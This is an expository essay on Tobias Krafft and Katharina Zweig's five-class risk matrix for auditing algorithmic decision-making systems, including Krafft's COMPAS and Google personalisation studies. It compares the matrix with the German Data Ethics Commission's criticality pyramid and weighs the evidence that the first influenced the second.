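# Tobias Krafft, the German Data Ethics Commission's criticality pyramid and the EU AI Act

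## Krafft and the German debate on regulating algorithms before 2019

Tobias D. Krafft is a German computer scientist who studies how outsiders can check software used to assess people. In January 2019 he and Katharina Zweig, a professor of computer science in Kaiserslautern, proposed sorting such software into five classes by risk, with stricter duties in each higher class. In October of that year the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), an expert body appointed by the German federal government, published a five-level "criticality pyramid" based on a similar idea. The European Union's AI Act later included risk tiers too. The three schemes are clearly similar, but it is harder to establish whether the first influenced the other two. Part of the answer depends on what people in Germany were already proposing before Krafft and Zweig wrote.

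Krafft came to the subject through the Algorithm Accountability Lab, Zweig's research group at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, where he wrote his master's thesis in 2017 with Zweig as first examiner. They later published together. *Was kann „Künstliche Intelligenz“ (KI)* (Krafft 2019), his slides for a legal-technology workshop in May 2019, lists him as affiliated with both the university and a company called Trusted AI GmbH.

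### ADM systems, transparency and traceability

The software in question is called an algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system. In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), Krafft and Zweig (2019) define it as a system that takes information about a person and computes a single number from it. That number then determines or informs a decision about the person. It may stand for a category, such as one of the 39 no-claims classes a car insurer assigns to drivers. It may also be a score that ranks people against each other, and their example is the credit score of Schufa, Germany's best-known credit bureau.

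In credit scoring, a lender wants to predict who will repay. Experts can write the rules by hand, which makes the software an "expert system". Alternatively, the lender can collect records of past customers, including whether each one repaid, and run a learning procedure that looks for the characteristics most closely correlated with repayment. The known outcomes are the "ground truth", and the procedure produces a statistical model. A second, much simpler algorithm then applies the model to each new applicant. Somebody also has to choose a quality measure, by which the lender judges whether the model is good enough to use. Krafft and Zweig concentrate on learned systems, and argue that in most cases the learning procedure and the rules it has produced are what need checking.

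Krafft and Zweig's main distinction is between *transparency* and *traceability* (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*). Transparency means that the operator provides information about what data went in, how the system learned, how well it performs and where it sits in the decision process. Traceability means that an inspector can test whether that information is true. A lender that names its data sources has been transparent, but traceability requires more, such as access to the training data. Krafft and Zweig deliberately depart from the weaker meaning the German word has in consumer protection, where an explanation is *nachvollziehbar* if the consumer can follow it.

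An inspector can sometimes test a system without seeing inside it. In a black-box analysis, the tester feeds in many inputs, records the outputs and draws conclusions from how the two are related. For example, an inspector could send a credit-scoring system thousands of invented applicants who differ only in sex or postcode. Krafft and Zweig credit Nicholas Diakopoulos, an American journalism scholar, with bringing this method from software engineering to public scrutiny of algorithms in 2014. Diakopoulos was also the second examiner of Krafft's thesis.

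The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, does little to address harms to groups. It restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, though with wide exceptions, and requires operators to inform people about the use of their data. An applicant may learn that a machine scored her but still have no way to find out whether it scores women worse than men.

### Two early audits

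Krafft's first audit was of COMPAS, a tool that several American states use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, advertised it with a statistic called the AUC (area under the curve). In *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2017), Krafft asked whether the AUC measures what judges need to know.

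The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. But judges deal with one defendant at a time, not pairs, and tend to treat those at the top of the scale as dangerous. Krafft therefore also used the positive predictive value of the first *k*, or PPV_k. If *k* people in the data reoffended, PPV_k is the proportion of reoffenders among the *k* people with the highest scores.

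The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 20 of 100 offenders reoffend, and a tool ranks 20 people who do not reoffend at the top, followed directly by the 20 reoffenders. Each reoffender outranks 60 of the 80 others, so the AUC is 0.75, but the PPV_k is zero. Krafft derived the highest and lowest PPV_k compatible with a given AUC, and pointed out that such tools are accepted with an AUC of 0.75.

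He then turned to real data, which the news organisation ProPublica had published, on people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014:

| COMPAS scale | People | Reoffended within two years (*k*) | Reoffenders among the top *k* | AUC | PPV_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | 11,777 | 4,262 | 2,260 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| New violent offence | 12,526 | 1,085 | 220 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

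The two scales look equally good when measured by AUC, but PPV_k shows that four out of five people at the top of the violence scale committed no new violent offence that the data recorded. This is partly because violent reoffending was rare (8.7 per cent), and even a decent tool will flag many people wrongly when there are few cases to find. COMPAS still did more than twice as well as picking at random. Krafft acknowledged the low base rate, but thought a hit rate of 20 per cent was too low to base a criminal sentence on. He also noted that the test covered only one tool in one county, and that it was unclear how the sheriff's office had defined reoffending or whether everyone had been free for the full two years.

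At the end of the thesis, Krafft turned to politics. German courts were not using such tools, so the country could still learn from American mistakes. He adopted two demands from a manifesto by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that ADM processes must be traceable and that democratic societies have a duty to make them so. He also remarked that a recidivism score, unlike a car-insurance tier, can decide the course of a life. This remark already contains the idea that scrutiny should grow with the stakes, which underlies risk classes, though it is not a scheme of risk classes yet.

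The second study was a black-box analysis on a much larger scale. Before the federal election of September 2017, many people worried that personalised search results and news feeds shut each user into a separate world of information, a "filter bubble". Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned a test of Google under the name "Datenspende" (data donation). *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) reported the results. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google and Google News every four hours while the browser was open, using 16 terms: seven parties and nine leading politicians. The plug-in sent the first page of results to the researchers' server.

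Volunteers installed it 4,384 times, but an early version for Firefox gave every user the same identification number, so the team had to discard that version's data. After further cleaning, 1,705 users remained for Google's ordinary search and 1,550 for Google News.

The researchers compared the result lists of pairs of users who had searched for the same term at the same time. A search for a politician returned about nine links, and two users shared between seven and eight of them on average, which left one or two that Google could have personalised. For parties the difference was larger, at two to almost four links, but much of it came from location, because users in different towns saw different local party branches. When the team removed the recognisably local pages, the difference for the Greens fell from 3.1 links to 1.0. For the CSU, the Bavarian conservatives, it stayed above three,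 and the team suspected that news items were the cause. Some lists had almost nothing in common with the rest, and many of these contained foreign-language pages.

On average, the study found little room for personalisation. The donors had volunteered, many after reading about the project on the news site Spiegel Online, and were not a representative sample. Krafft and his colleagues assumed a representative sample would show about the same degree of personalisation, which is plausible but untested. They also could not explain from outside Google why it showed news boxes to some users but not to others who ran the same search at the same time.

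Krafft and Zweig cite both studies in the 2019 report. The thesis supports their claim that COMPAS is wrong about 80 per cent of the offenders it marks as a high risk for violence. They use the Google study to argue that a search engine that personalises little needs less oversight than one that personalises heavily, but only if someone keeps measuring how much it personalises.

### What others had proposed by 2018

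The idea that control should fit the risk predates Krafft and Zweig. Its clearest earlier statement came from vzbv, the organisation that would later publish their report. vzbv's *Algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, a 15-page paper of theses from December 2017, proposed a three-step procedure. A state-mandated control system would first determine whether an ADM process was "relevant", meaning that it could significantly affect individuals and society. If so, inspectors would examine whether it was lawful and fit for its purpose, and what social consequences it had. They would then choose a remedy case by case, from disclosure duties, through changes to the data or the algorithm, to a ban as the last resort.

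The vzbv suggested provisional criteria for relevance: the operator's economic and political power, consumers' dependence on the good in question, the risk of discrimination, the number of people affected and the size of the effect on their lives. It also pointed to a working paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, in which Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner had by 2017 drafted a tool for estimating the potential impact of a decision system.

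The theses only partly graded duties by risk. They set a threshold below which a system would escape inspection and a range of remedies above it, but no fixed scale in between. An operator could not have worked out in advance which duties would apply to its product, because that depended on criteria that nobody had yet written and on decisions in individual cases. The five regulatory classes of 2019 were an answer to that problem.

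Krafft and Zweig cite vzbv's theses on the need to keep measures proportionate. Their view of competition also suggests vzbv's influence. vzbv observed that using a variety of ADM processes for the same task makes it less likely that one uniform judgement will shape a whole area of life, and Krafft and Zweig likewise treat competition between systems as lowering the potential for harm. vzbv in turn drew on working papers that Zweig had written for AlgorithmWatch in 2016, including her list of the levels at which an algorithm can go wrong. Because they were reading each other's work by 2018, it is difficult to attribute any single idea to one author.

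A popular shorthand in the debate was the "algorithm TÜV", named after the technical inspection associations best known for testing German cars. The phrase suggests that software, too, should pass an inspection before anyone may use it. vzbv treated an algorithm TÜV as one possible element of a control system, alongside company algorithm officers and existing regulators such as the financial supervisor BaFin. It considered advance approval only for systems that put life or health at risk, such as self-driving cars. There was already a precedent in high-frequency trading, where firms on German stock exchanges needed a licence, had to label orders generated by algorithms and had to let the exchange supervisor inspect the algorithm.

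Taken literally, an algorithm TÜV would only pass or fail a system, without grading it. If every ADM system had to pass, systems that recommend clothing would bear the same burden as those used for medical diagnosis. Krafft and Zweig object to this because a customer who gets a bad clothing suggestion notices it and can shop elsewhere, and because equal scrutiny for all systems would tie up public and private resources and hold back innovation.

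In 2018, the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen, SVRV), which advises the federal government, also published a report on consumer-friendly scoring. The German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) wrote a study for the council that year on the technical and legal aspects of algorithmic decisions. In arguing for graded control, Krafft and Zweig cite the council's report for facts about the Schufa score and about "telematics" car insurance, where the premium depends on monitored driving. These citations show that they knew the council's work, but not whether the council or the society had tied duties to levels of risk.

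### The Data Ethics Commission

Meanwhile, in early 2018, the Christian Democrats, their Bavarian sister party and the Social Democrats signed a federal coalition agreement that promised to make algorithmic decisions open to checks, especially for unlawful discrimination, and announced a data ethics commission. Marit Hansen, a member of the commission and the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, described its origins and work in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation. The coalition wanted a framework within a year for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, artificial intelligence and digital innovation. It hoped that settling the ethical questions would speed up digital development and defuse conflicts over data.

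In June 2018 the interior and justice ministries sent the commission its lead questions under three headings: algorithmic prediction and decision processes, artificial intelligence, and data. The commission's mandate was to develop ethical standards that would protect individuals, preserve social cohesion and promote prosperity. It was also to recommend how to implement them, including options for regulation, but its mandate did not extend to drafting laws.

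The government appointed most of the commission's members in a personal capacity. The vzbv, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the federal data protection commissioner each held an institutional seat and could send different people as needed. Christiane Wendehorst and Christiane Woopen co-chaired the commission. Its members came from law, medical ethics, philosophy, theology, economics, computer science and statistics, but few had thorough training in ethics. Lawyers were the largest group, which Hansen considered in keeping with the mandate, and far fewer members worked mainly on information technology.

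The deadline made this harder. The same word can mean different things to a lawyer and a computer scientist, and Hansen noted in FIfF-Kommunikation that a mixed group needs time at the start to sort out such differences. The members were unpaid and had other jobs. They met every month for at least two days, invited outside experts to some sessions and exchanged views with other bodies, including the SVRV. The commission was short of both time and computer scientists, so it had good reason to look for existing ideas about algorithms. It was still in the middle of its work when vzbv published Krafft and Zweig's report on 22 January 2019.

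## The Kaiserslautern risk matrix and its five classes

Krafft and Zweig wanted regulators to concentrate on the systems whose mistakes do the most damage. They proposed a risk matrix, a chart with one axis for how much harm a system's wrong decisions could do and another for how easily the people affected can get a second judgement. They divided the chart into five zones, the regulatory classes 0 to 4, and attached duties to each. Each position on the chart represents a particular use of an ADM system, so the same program can appear in several places.

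They presented this as a new method, arguing that the 2018 reports by the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs and the German Informatics Society had barely distinguished between systems of different risk. That is their own reading of rival proposals, but it shows that they regarded distinguishing systems by risk as their contribution.

### Potential harm

Potential harm has two parts. The first is the sum of the harms that wrong decisions do to individuals. The second is any harm to society beyond this sum, which Krafft and Zweig call "superlinear" because it can grow faster than the number of people affected.

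False stories on a social network show why the second part matters. A user can dismiss one in a few seconds, so the harm to each person is small, but millions of them can destroy trust in a government or in democracy. With credit scoring, both parts are large. A reliable borrower with a bad score may be unable to build a house. If scores are generally too generous, banks will eventually stop lending, and if they are too harsh, the economy loses opportunities.

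Krafft and Zweig estimate these harms using what they call a socioinformatic analysis. The analyst first identifies everyone who could suffer, cause, increase or reduce the harm, including the people whose work the system takes over. The analyst then considers how people's behaviour will change once the system is running. For example, bank staff may start to follow the system's recommendation without much thought, and loan applicants may learn to manipulate their scores.

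Krafft and Zweig used airline seating as an example. A passenger survey found that 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, against an average of 18 per cent across airlines. This was only an annoyance for each passenger, but a Royal Aeronautical Society study pointed out that in an evacuation, separated families would try to reach each other, possibly against the flow towards the exits, and slow everyone down. Krafft and Zweig concluded that the seating algorithm needed permanent monitoring.

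The example also shows how much a rating depends on the analyst's imagination, since somebody had to think of an evacuation. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel later called this a general weakness of such ratings in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a white paper for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme. They wrote that harms from AI systems are hard to foresee and that a rating greatly simplifies a complicated situation, but they still considered the approach promising.

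### Getting a second judgement

The second axis, re-evaluation, depends partly on competition, since a dissatisfied customer can try another shop's recommendations. A monopoly removes this option, but a right of appeal can partly replace it. For example, some German states already checked income tax returns automatically. A taxpayer cannot choose a different tax office, but she can lodge an objection and have a human official look at her case. Krafft and Zweig think a human should be available for this when decisions are important.

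On the chart, harm increases from left to right, and re-evaluation becomes harder from top to bottom. Product recommendations sit in the green top left corner. Krafft and Zweig put China's citizen score, planned from 2020, in the red bottom right corner. As they described it, the state would combine data on loan repayments, social contacts, criminal offences and people's movements into one measure of loyal behaviour. People with low scores could lose the right to travel abroad or to practise certain professions. The state would be the only assessor, so nobody could get a second judgement.

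This example does not quite fit the definition of the horizontal axis, which measures harm from *wrong* decisions. Krafft and Zweig feared that the score would enable a new kind of totalitarianism, and a perfectly accurate score would do that at least as well as a faulty one.

### The same software in different classes

Most of the report's examples are recommender systems, which use people's past behaviour to choose and rank items for them. The same technology can recommend coats or news articles, but the consequences of a bad choice differ. A poor clothing advert does almost no harm, while adverts for untested medical treatments could seriously hurt vulnerable people. Krafft and Zweig suggest that it might be better not to use learning systems for such medical adverts at all.

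The risk can also change with the audience, even when the software and the data stay the same. The writer James Bridle noticed that YouTube's autoplay function led small children to increasingly strange videos, apparently stitched together by computer so that the system would recommend them. Toddlers cannot click away from such a video as an adult can, so their presence in the audience calls for much stricter transparency duties.

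Krafft and Zweig take their conditions for a filter bubble from the internet activist Eli Pariser, who drew public attention to the idea in a 2011 book. By their summary of his account, a filter bubble can only arise if people rely on one source or on several with the same slant, the source personalises what it shows, the results differ completely between users, and the content is politically sensitive or similarly critical. The 2017 data donation found too little personalisation on Google for a filter bubble, but Google could change that with a single internal setting, without telling anyone.

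A system's risk can also change with the market. In 2019, drivers could still choose car insurance without telematics, and Krafft and Zweig saw no wider harm to society in the telematics tariffs. They wrote that if that choice disappeared, the risk would rise drastically and a ban might become necessary.

### What operators must do in each class

The duties accumulate, so the operator of a class 3 system must also do everything required in the classes below.

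Clothing adverts are in class 0, where operators have no transparency duties and inspectors act only on suspicion. If a recommender seems to show one group of customers more expensive clothes than another, an inspector would compare the average prices and test whether the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the authorities can treat it like any other deception of consumers, and the system may move up to class 1. The German Informatics Society wanted operators to register every ADM system with a supervisory body, but Krafft and Zweig saw no general need for this in class 0.

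As a rule of thumb, any ADM system used in a decision process subject to legal requirements belongs at least in Class 1. Operators must provide a standing interface for black-box analysis. They must also name the learning method, explain who makes the final decision, and say which quality measure they use and how well the system scores on it. There are more than 20 such measures, and Krafft's work on COMPAS had shown how differently the same tool can score on two of them.

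Google's search engine falls into class 1 as long as it personalises results only a little. Krafft and Zweig checked how well the company already met the requirements. Google had published more than 150 pages of guidelines for the people who rate its search results, and it openly described the search process as fully automated. But it kept the ratings secret, said almost nothing about its current learning method and offered no interface for scientific checks.

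In class 2, where the potential harm is serious and re-evaluation is limited, operators must also disclose which characteristics the system uses and where the data come from. Inspectors can then look for legally doubtful variables such as age or sex, and for substitutes that reveal them, such as purchases in a chemist's shop, which give a good indication of a customer's sex. Operators must also provide the system's results in a form that lets inspectors recalculate the quality figures. The example for this class is personalised job adverts on platforms such as Stepstone, which might show some vacancies only to young people. Krafft and Zweig found that Stepstone had published neither its training data nor its quality measure.

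Class 3 requires full traceability. Inspectors receive the training data itself and can check it for errors and bias. They also receive either the program code or enough detail about the learning procedure to repeat the training. The code alone may be of little use. The tax calculation software that France released in 2017 contained about 17,000 variables and was written in its own programming language. France did not release the compiler needed to run it, so participants in a hackathon had to write one.

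Operators in class 3 may also use only explainable learning methods. Krafft and Zweig count linear regression, logistic regression and single decision trees as explainable, provided the data do not have too many dimensions. They exclude neural networks, based on the state of research at the time. Limiting the choice of methods goes further than requiring disclosure, because it restricts how engineers may build the system and could force them to give up accuracy.

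Software that decides which voters see which election adverts belongs in class 3. German broadcasting rules give parties with at least one approved state list of candidates access to radio and television airtime, and Krafft and Zweig thought the same principle should apply online. The software could favour one party without anyone intending it. A black-box test yields only statistical evidence of this, and Krafft and Zweig wanted more certainty where an election was at stake. They also considered compulsory registration with a state body for systems in class 3 and above.

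In Krafft and Zweig's overview, operators should not use a learning system in class 4 unless they can prove that its overall benefit outweighs the risk. The detailed description of the class omits this exception. Krafft and Zweig leave open who should decide which systems a society does not want, and suggest that this may require new democratic procedures.

### Who decides where a system belongs

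Krafft and Zweig give no units or numerical thresholds for either axis, and they acknowledge that where a system is placed depends on one's point of view. The Chinese government, for example, would put its citizen score much further to the left because it would think the benefit to society far outweighs the harm.

Krafft and Zweig proposed to deal with such disagreements in workshops with consumer advocates, social media companies, start-ups, politicians and lawyers. The participants would place more examples on the chart, decide who should receive the disclosed information and who should have access to the interfaces, and check whether five is the right number of classes. The division had proved "stable" in discussions with experts, but Krafft and Zweig did not claim to have tested it systematically. Their most urgent recommendation was to find out whether the matrix is useful. They hoped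 each group would largely agree in the end, but did not say who would decide if it could not.

When the information needed to place a system is missing, Krafft and Zweig assume the worst. They put Facebook's news feed in class 2, one class above Google's search engine, because outsiders could hardly measure how much Facebook personalised it. Assuming the worst gives companies a reason to disclose more than they have to. It is a little unfair to Facebook, though, since Krafft and Zweig attribute the difficulty to technical obstacles and data protection, and not simply to a lack of openness.

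Because risk depends on context, they also rejected an algorithm TÜV. An inspector approving recommender software would not know whether it would sell coats or distribute election adverts. They did support a state agency that would enforce the transparency duties and carry out some of the checks, alongside consumer organisations and other existing bodies. They wanted one general law on ADM systems, with details for each field, because the same method of rating risk applies at work, at school and in the welfare system.

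### The 2020 revision

Krafft helped to revise the matrix in two publications. One was *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report by the interdisciplinary AI Ethics Impact Group. The group proposed a label for AI systems, modelled on the energy label for household appliances, with grades for values such as privacy and justice. A system's class would determine the minimum grades it needed. For example, a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value. The group renamed the vertical axis "dependence on the decision", which covered human control over the outcome, the ability to switch to another system and the ability to challenge a decision. It also specified that regulators assign the classes.

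The other was an article that Krafft and Zweig wrote with Pascal König, a social scientist at Kaiserslautern. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* appeared online in October 2020 and in print in 2022. It kept the five classes but gave them a new justification based on agency theory.

Agency theory deals with delegation, in which a "principal", such as a client, relies on an "agent", such as a lawyer, who has his own interests and knows more about the job. "Agency loss" is the difference between what the agent does and what the principal can legitimately expect of him. In the article, the principal is the person the system makes decisions about or for, even if somebody else bought it. A job applicant did not choose the employer's software, but she can still expect it not to discriminate against her. The agent is the system together with the people who commission, design and run it.

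This changed both axes. Potential harm now means the harm that agency loss would cause. Some wrong decisions are unavoidable, as they are with human decision-makers, so the concern is bad decisions that the system could have avoided. The new definition also fits the citizen score better, because a system can work as its operator intends and still violate the legitimate interests of the people it rates.

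The vertical axis became the "scope for agency loss". It depends on whether people can switch to another system, whether they can judge the current system's performance from what they see, whether it is complex enough to behave unpredictably, and whether it runs without human review. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a harm by its probability. Krafft and colleagues chose "scope" because the probabilities may be unknown, and they treated that uncertainty as a reason for stricter regulation.

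The second of these factors corrects a weakness in the 2019 version, where competition alone lowered a system's risk rating. For example, a search engine might favour its own products when it places adverts. Its users could switch to a competitor, but they don't know what unbiased placement would look like over thousands of searches, so they have no reason to leave.

The article then matches each class to a form of accountability:

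| Class | Example in 2019 | Accountability in 2020 | Example in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clothing adverts | Market: dissatisfied customers leave | Clothes sent on approval |
| 1 | Google search with little personalisation | Outcome: basic disclosure and black-box tests | Advert placement in a search engine |
| 2 | Job adverts | Objectives: checks on what the system is optimising | Selection of job applicants |
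| 3 | Delivery of election adverts | Process: full audit of data, training and quality tests | Breast cancer diagnosis from scans |
| 4 | China's citizen score (highest-risk corner) | No use | Lethal autonomous weapons, as a controversial case |

The form used in class 2 is hardly possible with people. An employer can watch what a recruiter does but cannot inspect her motives. An inspector can, however, test whether software has a given property, such as meeting a definition of fairness, without fully auditing how it was built.

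Some rules became softer. In 2019, explainable methods were compulsory in class 3, but in the article Krafft and colleagues write only that regulators may need to require them. Election adverts no longer have a fixed class either. Krafft and colleagues mention the dispute over whether to ban targeted political advertising as a sign that the boundary of class 4 is open to debate.

They also say that there are no hard thresholds between the classes and that regulators must still examine each case in detail. This weakens one of the scheme's main advantages over vzbv's 2017 proposal, under which companies could not work out their duties in advance. With the matrix, companies can see what each class would require of them, but they cannot always tell which class they are in.

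An audit cannot settle every question about a system, even after the system has been classified. Krafft and colleagues return to tools that predict reoffending, the subject of Krafft's thesis. An inspector can check whether such a tool meets a given standard, but somebody first has to decide how much worse it is to lock up a harmless person than to release one who will offend again. They suggest there may be strong reasons to involve the people affected by that choice rather than leave it to regulators alone.

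## The Data Ethics Commission's pyramid and what it owes to Kaiserslautern

The German justice ministry presented the Data Ethics Commission's report on 23 October 2019. It had 240 pages and 75 recommendations, according to *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a Science Media Center briefing for journalists. Seven of the recommendations set out a scheme resembling Krafft and Zweig's, with five levels of algorithmic system ordered by the harm they could do. The scheme proposed no special duties for systems at the lowest level and a ban on those at the highest.

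### How the commission measured criticality

In the short version of its report, the Datenethikkommission based a system's criticality on its potential for harm, meaning the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. The commission gave no formula for combining them.

Severity depends on which rights and interests are at stake, such as privacy, life or freedom from discrimination. It also depends on how much one person could lose, how many people the system affects, their combined losses, and any harm to society beyond that total. Losses count even when they are hard to value in money.

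Likelihood depends on the software's role in the decision, how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether anyone can reverse them. Reversibility is slightly odd here, because being able to undo a harm makes it less severe, not less likely. The commission added that likelihood and severity can both vary with the operator's market power and with whether the operator is public or private.

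The commission distinguished three ways in which software can enter a decision. In an "algorithm-based" decision on a loan, for example, a loan officer reads the credit score along with other papers and makes up her own mind. In an "algorithm-driven" decision, she still signs, but the score leaves her little real choice. An "algorithm-determined" decision goes out automatically. The commission wrote that systems of the first two kinds can affect people almost as strongly in practice as full automation, and it wanted legal protection against them too. Krafft and Zweig also worried about bank staff who follow a recommendation without much thought.

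The commission covered a wider range of systems than Krafft and Zweig, who concentrated on learned systems that assess people. It treated AI as one kind of algorithmic system and applied its scheme to all algorithmic systems, including those that process no personal data.

### The five levels

| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | Only the general quality rules that also apply to products without software |
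| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, information for the people affected, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or clear | In addition, approval before launch |
| 4 | Considerable | In addition, stricter transparency and a live interface through which the authorities can monitor the system |
| 5 | Untenable | A full or partial ban |

Most of these duties are suggestions. The commission introduced them with "for example" in its diagram of the pyramid, and in its recommendations it wrote only that approval procedures *can* be justified at level 3. The thresholds are also loose, because the commission did not specify how much harm counts as "some" or "considerable", and the label for level 3 mixes how often harm could occur with how serious it could be.

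For companies, the line between levels 1 and 2 probably matters most, because specific regulation begins there. From level 2 upwards, operators must tell people when and to what extent they use an algorithmic system. They must also publish an assessment of the risks of discrimination and of harm to people's self-determination, privacy, physical safety and property. The assessment must include measures of quality and fairness, such as the system's error rates overall and for particular groups. At every level, operators must label a machine if people might mistake it for a human being and the confusion matters ethically.

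At level 4, transparency can go as far as publishing the factors used in the calculation, their weights, the underlying data and the decision model. For a bank, this would mean publishing how it scores its customers.

The commission was stricter with the state. It regarded public authorities' use of algorithmic systems as especially sensitive in general and wanted it to undergo at least a comprehensive risk assessment. For state systems at level 4, it considered giving everyone a right to information that they could use without stating a reason.

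The commission also used criticality outside the pyramid. For example, it expected the right liability rules to depend partly on how critical a system is. Krafft and Zweig's classes are narrower, since they govern what operators must disclose and what inspectors may check.

### Where the pyramid matches the matrix

The most obvious similarity is that both schemes have five levels, but this is weak evidence of influence. Engineers had long been grading risks. Heesen and colleagues point to ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, which sorts systems into four levels with increasingly strict development requirements. Any scale from "no duties" to "ban" needs a few steps in between, and Krafft and Zweig were not sure that five was the right number. The steps don't line up either, since Krafft and Zweig's class 1 and the Commission's level 2 are both second from the bottom but impose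 quite different duties.

The accounts of harm match more closely. Krafft and Zweig split potential harm into the sum of what individuals suffer and an additional "superlinear" harm to society. The commission likewise listed the sum of potential harms and, separately, a harm to society that can far exceed the total of individual cases. This is a rather specific division to share, though others could have arrived at it independently.

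Both groups also insisted on judging a system in its surroundings. The commission wanted regulators to look at the whole "socio-technical system", including everyone involved from the choice of training data to the correction of mistakes after launch. This is close to Krafft and Zweig's socioinformatic analysis, but technology researchers had been discussing socio-technical systems for decades, so the commission need not have got the idea from Kaiserslautern.

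Some of the commission's other criteria seem to come from vzbv. Its theses of December 2017 included market power, discrimination, the number of people affected and the size of the effect on each person. vzbv had a seat on the commission, so it could have proposed these criteria directly.

### Where the two designs differ

The biggest difference in what the two schemes measure is that Krafft and Zweig's chart has a second axis, for re-evaluation, while the commission uses a single scale. Two of the items that feed into that scale, market power and reversibility, partly overlap with re-evaluation. But reversing an effect is not the same as getting a second judgement. If a bank wrongly turns down a couple who want to buy a house, a second bank may lend them the money a month later. That is a successful re-evaluation, but somebody else may have bought the house by then.

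The duties differ even more. The matrix requires a standing interface for black-box tests from class 1, the second-lowest class. The commission reserved its live interface for level 4, the second-highest level. The two interfaces differ somewhat in purpose, since the commission intended its own for continuous official supervision rather than black-box tests. Still, the commission would hardly have moved its most similar instrument from near the bottom to near the top if it had simply copied the matrix.

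Krafft and Zweig thought checks after the fact were not enough for telematics car insurance, and wanted insurers to provide a standing interface so that inspectors could keep testing for discrimination. The commission discussed telematics tariffs in its chapter on data, without using the pyramid, and proposed limits on the product itself. Insurers would have to show a clear causal link between the data and the risk, stay out of the core of people's private lives, and keep the price gap between personalised and ordinary tariffs below a fixed percentage, which the commission did not specify.

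Advance approval begins at level 3 of the pyramid and has no counterpart in the matrix. Krafft and Zweig had rejected an algorithm TÜV because the risk depends on how people use the software. Their objection is weaker against the commission's version, which would assess a particular application and the people around it. The commission also went further than vzbv, which in 2017 had considered advance approval only where life or health was at risk.

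The commission was also tougher on large platforms than Krafft and Zweig, who had put Facebook and Google no higher than class 2. It gave such companies their own group of recommendations and was willing to consider a licensing procedure for those that act as gatekeepers to public debate. It also wanted to require these gatekeepers to offer users a balanced selection of news and opinion, at least as an additional option.

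The commission was more lenient than Krafft and Zweig about the choice of technology. They allowed only explainable learning methods in class 3, while none of the commission's levels excludes a method outright. The commission did welcome research on explainable AI and thought operators should explain individual decisions in certain areas. It also noted that the state's duty to give reasons for its decisions can limit how complex the state's systems may be.

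Both schemes end in a ban, but the commission allowed for a partial one, and Krafft and Zweig's overview left room for exceptions. Krafft and Zweig illustrated their top class with China's citizen score, while the short version of the commission's report has no example for level 5. However, the commission wrote in its ethical principles that human dignity forbids measuring a person's whole life digitally, which would rule out much of what Krafft and Zweig feared about the citizen score.

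The commission also used the word *Nachvollziehbarkeit* differently. For Krafft and Zweig, it meant that an inspector can check whether an operator's information is true. In its general principles, the commission grouped it with transparency and explainability, saying that users should be able to understand and control a system and that the people affected should learn enough to challenge a decision. The commission came closer to Krafft and Zweig's meaning only in a later recommendation on documentation, where it asked operators to describe their data and models so that supervisors can follow them during an inspection. This may be an example of the misunderstandings between disciplines that Marit Hansen described in FIfF-Kommunikation. The commission did not adopt the distinction that Krafft and Zweig cared about most.

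### The evidence for influence

The most direct evidence is a sentence by Heesen and colleagues, written after the European Commission proposed its AI regulation in April 2021. According to them, the Data Ethics Commission built on a model of criticality levels "in Anlehnung an Zweig & Krafft" (roughly, "following" or "modelled on" Zweig and Krafft). They cite page 173 of the Data Ethics Commission's full report.

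This claim is specific and gives a page number, which makes it stronger evidence than any resemblance. But it is second-hand, and the sentence doesn't make clear whether the commission acknowledged an influence on that page or Heesen and colleagues were describing a likeness they saw. The German phrase is also vague and could mean anything from a close adaptation to a loose starting point. The white paper has more authors than the three named on its cover, and it would be less independent evidence if any of them had worked with Krafft or Zweig.

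The short version of the commission's report names neither of them. That means little, because it cites no academic literature at all.

The commission had the opportunity to use their work. Klaus Müller, who then headed vzbv, was a member. Krafft and Zweig's report is dated 22 January 2019, although vzbv did not publish it until early May. The government had set up the commission in July 2018, so Müller's organisation had the report about halfway through the commission's work. The other members still had five months to read it after the May release. It is unclear whether Krafft or Zweig was among the outside experts the commission invited to its meetings.

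Müller's membership shows only how the idea could have reached the commission. At least one competing proposal could have reached it the same way. vzbv had also commissioned a report on a control system for algorithms from Mario Martini, a professor of administrative law in Speyer, who sat on the commission himself and could present his ideas to his colleagues in person. Administrative lawyers routinely deal with approval procedures and supervisory powers, so Martini is a more likely source for those parts of the pyramid than Krafft and Zweig, whose proposal had no approval stage.

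The commission's proposals draw more clearly on data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation already required an impact assessment when the processing of personal data was likely to put people at high risk. The commission extended this tool to other data and to risks outside data protection, and made it the core of level 2. Krafft and Zweig don't require operators to publish such an assessment in any of their classes. The commission also wanted operators of critical systems to appoint a contact person, and compared the role to that of a company's data protection officer. This influence is unsurprising, since the commission's members included the federal data protection commissioner Ulrich Kelber, his Schleswig-Holstein counterpart Hansen, and Rolf Schwartmann, who chaired a data protection association.

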